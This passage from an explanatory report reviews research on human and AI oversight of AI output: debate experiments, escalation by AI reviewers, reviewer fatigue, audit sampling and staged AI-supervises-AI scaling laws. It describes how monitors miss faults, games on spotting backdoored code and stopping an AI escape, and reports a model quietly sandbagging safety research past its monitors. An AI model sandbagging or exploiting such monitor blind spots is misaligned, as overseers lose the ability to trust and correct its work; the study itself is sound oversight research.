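This would greatly reduce the time needed to judge well. But the proof assumes that the debaters can find any error, that every step has a definite right answer, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It is hard to see how a judgment such as "this paragraph is misleading" could be broken into steps like these. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether debates between real language models need as little reading.

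A hurried judge's mistakes also matter more when the outcome depends on one step. If the judge gets the disputed step wrong 10% of the time, the debate can produce the wrong answer 10% of the time, however many other steps are correct. A majority vote of three independent judges would reduce this to 2.8%, but take three times as much human work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for such mistakes in a related setting where a person questions a single AI. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Each organisation would have to measure both rates, and the second probably rises under time pressure.

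*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges. The 507 participants weren't experts on the topics, which were little-known scientific and technological developments. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The transcripts were at most 600 words, which takes about three minutes to read.

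Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% is still a poor score. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, too few to be confident that debate left people more accurate than the single AI did.

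Carro and colleagues tried several ways to make human judges more accurate. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate did not help; accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. An organisation with spare time would therefore do better to collect more independent votes than to have judges discuss the question.

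Keeping only the most confident judgments also raised accuracy. In the pooled data, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those that people rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence. Only 27.6% of judgments were that confident, so an organisation would need to collect three to four judgments for each one it kept.

Each person in the experiment judged one debate, with no queue and no time to form habits. One of the two statements was always false, which gave people an obvious reason to look for a mistake. Judges who read a hundred debates a day about answers that are nearly always right might behave very differently.

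### Splitting a task into parts

A reviewer who can't check a long answer may be able to check its parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on the questions on which the AI model GPT-5-mini was least confident, as part of a larger study with more than 420 people and 1,886 questions. The model split each question into an average of nine smaller ones and answered them all. People then answered the 20% of smaller questions on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined the results.

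This method was right more often than unaided people on questions that required a web search (by 10 percentage points), very hard academic questions (by 18 points) and questions about long texts (by 25 points). It did 42 points worse on graduate-level science. These figures are imprecise because the test used only 122 questions across eight datasets.

The gain on long texts also shows little about human checking. The method saved human time mostly by leaving the work to the AI. People had to answer only 0.5% of the smaller questions on those texts, so nearly all of the improvement presumably came from the AI's own answers.

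Splitting tasks into smaller questions brought no improvement on three question sets where people had to judge whether someone, often an AI, was acting deceptively. GPT-5-mini divided up the topic of the conversation rather than the question of deception. If an AI was giving gardening advice, the smaller questions were about gardening, and none asked whether its behaviour was suspicious. If the AI that divides up a task overlooks a danger, reviewers can answer every question carefully and still never consider it.

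*Trustworthy Agentic AI* draws a similar distinction between mathematics and coding, where single steps often have verifiable answers, and open-ended work by agents, which often has no such answers. The best evidence for step-by-step checking comes from mathematics and coding.

### AI reviewers that escalate some cases

With escalation, an AI reviewer handles most items alone and passes the rest to people. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority.

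The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority of about five people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Giving raters the AI's search results and selected quotations raised this to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they followed the AI too often when it was wrong. Raters shown a case for each verdict, as in a one-round debate, did no better than unaided raters, perhaps because they ignored the text, which was twice as long as in the next longest version.

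People could not correct mistakes in the sentences they never saw, which limited how much they could improve accuracy. The AI made about 236 mistakes, 111 among the 280 escalated sentences and 125 among the 1,638 it handled alone. Even if people had judged every escalated sentence perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

The test used a realistic mix of true and false sentences, which is unusual in this research, but the raters were not overloaded. Their speeds are interesting anyway. In the first round they completed about 25 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. In a later round, when unaided raters' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, they took about 4.6 minutes. Jain and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to practice, but the raters may also have done better because they spent nearly twice as long on each sentence. (The later speed is an average that includes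 raters with AI help.)

By then, the search results and quotations no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone. An organisation would therefore need to keep testing whether its reviewers still benefit from the help they get.

Xu and colleagues found much less benefit from escalation. Across a wider range of tasks, it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so escalating exactly those questions could have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI was often confident when it was wrong, and on the deception questions its confidence did not predict whether it was right.

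### More time for fewer cases

The invented figures below show how escalation affects a reviewer's attention. An organisation produces 2,400 items a day, of which 24 (1%) are faulty, and one person has 480 minutes to review them. The AI reviewer's scores follow the equal-variance model from the airport section, with a d′ of about 2.55. For the human reviewer, Dmax is 95% and τ is 2 minutes.

| Items escalated | Minutes per item | Prevalence among them | Person's hit rate | Faults caught | Faults the person misses | Faults never escalated |
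|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.2 | 1% | 9% | 2.2 | 21.8 | 0 |
| 480 | 1 | 5% | 37% | 8.5 | 14.3 | 1.2 |
| 120 | 4 | 16% | 82% | 15.8 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 24 | 20 | 50% | 95% | 11.4 | 0.6 | 12.0 |

Escalating 120 items instead of all 2,400 lets the person catch seven times as many faults. The real benefit could be larger because the table doesn't account for the low-prevalence effect, which should weaken as faults become more common in the queue.

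If an AI escalates only the cases it can't decide, reviewers have more time for each one. This may improve their accuracy less than the added time suggests, because those cases tend to be hard for people too. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the majority judgment of raters was right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of the escalated ones. Reviewers may need much of the extra time to do as well as before.

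A manager who planted known faults in the person's queue would rate the last row best, because the person would catch 95% of them. But half of the real faults would never reach that queue. Managers should therefore plant the test faults in the workload before the AI reviewer sees it, so that the test measures the whole process.

People who see only escalated cases may also lose their skill with ordinary ones, as the Polish doctors who used AI may have done. Mitchell and colleagues connect this kind of decline to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. They recommend rotating reviewers and deliberately preserving their skills. Both measures are sensible, but they use some of the time that escalation saves.

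### Checking what the AI reviewer passes

To find out how many faults the AI passes, someone has to check a random sample of the items it passed. If a share p of those items is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of n items is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, which requires a sample of about 3 ÷ p items.

| Claim about the passed items | Items to check, all of which must prove sound | Time at two minutes each |
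|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 are faulty | 300 | 10 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 are faulty | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 are faulty | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |

One auditor working eight hours a day would need 125 days to check 30,000 items. If the auditor found a single fault, the required sample would grow to about 47,000 items, which would take nearly 200 days.

These figures also assume that auditors catch every fault, which is unlikely when faults are so rare. If they caught 69%, as Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers did at a prevalence of 2%, they would need to check about 43,000 items, which would take 1,450 hours.

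As with other audits, the sample needed barely grows with volume, so the audit is much easier for large organisations. One that passes a million items a day would need to check only 3% of one day's output, while one that passes 2,280 would have to check everything for 13 days. But the result applies only to the AI reviewer and the kind of work tested, so an organisation would have to repeat the audit after any major change to either. One that changed its model every month would need about six full-time auditors.

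Seeded tests require less human effort, because the AI reviewer can process a thousand known faults on its own. If it escalates 990 of them and about 1% of the organisation's work is faulty, about 1 in 10,000 passed items should be faulty. This estimate holds only if the planted faults are of the same kinds as the real ones and as hard to spot.

### How much to escalate

The best share of cases to escalate depends partly on how quickly reviewers tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulated human review of 125 actions by coding agents. An AI model scored each action's risk, and a simulated reviewer checked the ones above a threshold. The reviewer caught every dangerous action at first, but after a set number of reviews, the chance of catching one fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reached 20%.

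| Reviews before the reviewer starts to tire | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through with everything escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating about two-thirds of the actions to the reviewer was safer than escalating all of them. The AI allowed some dangerous actions by itself, but with fewer requests to review, the reviewer stayed alert for more of the rest.

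Turan assumed the reviewer's fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and the result follows directly from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would have let nothing dangerous through. Real people may tire faster or more slowly than the simulated reviewer, or hardly at all, like the airport screeners in Buser's hour-long test.

The simulated reviewer also made no mistakes when fresh, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. And 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, far more than a real user would see. The two-thirds figure therefore doesn't show how much a company should escalate. The company would first have to measure how much its reviewers can handle, as it would with the methods for assigning fraud cases under workload limits.

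### AI reviewers that work alone

There is a strong case for leaving more of the checking to AI. AI reviewers don't tire, and they are often better than the people available. Anthropic's classifier, for example, outperformed human reviewers by catching 89% of the dangerous commands. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.8% of the time before reading a debate and 90.4% afterwards, far more often than the human judges. But debate helped only some of the AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance.

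Debate can also help train AI without taking human time for each judgment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate with weaker models, instead of people, as the judges that reward stronger models. People still have to check that the judging models reward the right things.

The main argument against relying on AI reviewers is that their mistakes may coincide, and this also applies to AI that labels training data. Suppose an AI produces 100 faulty items and two AI reviewers each catch 80% of them. About 4 faulty items get past both reviewers if their misses are unrelated, but 20 do if they miss the same ones, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss mostly the same items, and a reviewer built on the model that produced the items may also share the misunderstandings that caused the faults.

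Some evidence suggests that using different kinds of reviewers improves oversight. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false background beliefs and had them discuss debates in panels of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were a mixture of models, but not when they were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In two of their deception datasets, Xu and colleagues found that people were better at spotting manipulation and the patterns of everyday fraud, while AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. These different strengths are a good reason to keep some human review even where AI is more accurate on average.

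AI reviewers can also miss problems in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed one of its models quietly doing weaker work on safety research.

A more ambitious plan is to have AI supervise AI in stages. People would check one model carefully, use it to supervise a somewhat stronger model, and then use that one to supervise the next. The human time required would stay roughly constant however capable the last model became, but a failure at any stage could undermine every later stage.

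Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work by having language models play four games, with a weaker model as the supervisor. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If a supervisor's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, its chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A supervisor rated 400 points lower than the system it oversees wins about 9% of the time. Splitting oversight into stages can improve the odds by narrowing the gap at each stage, but the supervisor has to win every stage. In one modeled example, oversight succeeds 15% of the time with one stage, 18% with two, and 16% with three, although the success rate for each individual stage rises from 15% to 43% to 55%.

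When the final model was 400 points stronger in general ability than the first supervisor, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates with the best number of stages:

| Game | What the supervisor had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
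| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger models. Debate did best partly because more capable judges chose better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The games only roughly approximate real supervision, and some of the hidden code would have been obvious to a person. All the players were AI models, so the estimates don't include how much human time the first stage would need, or how often a hurried person would approve the wrong model to supervise the rest.
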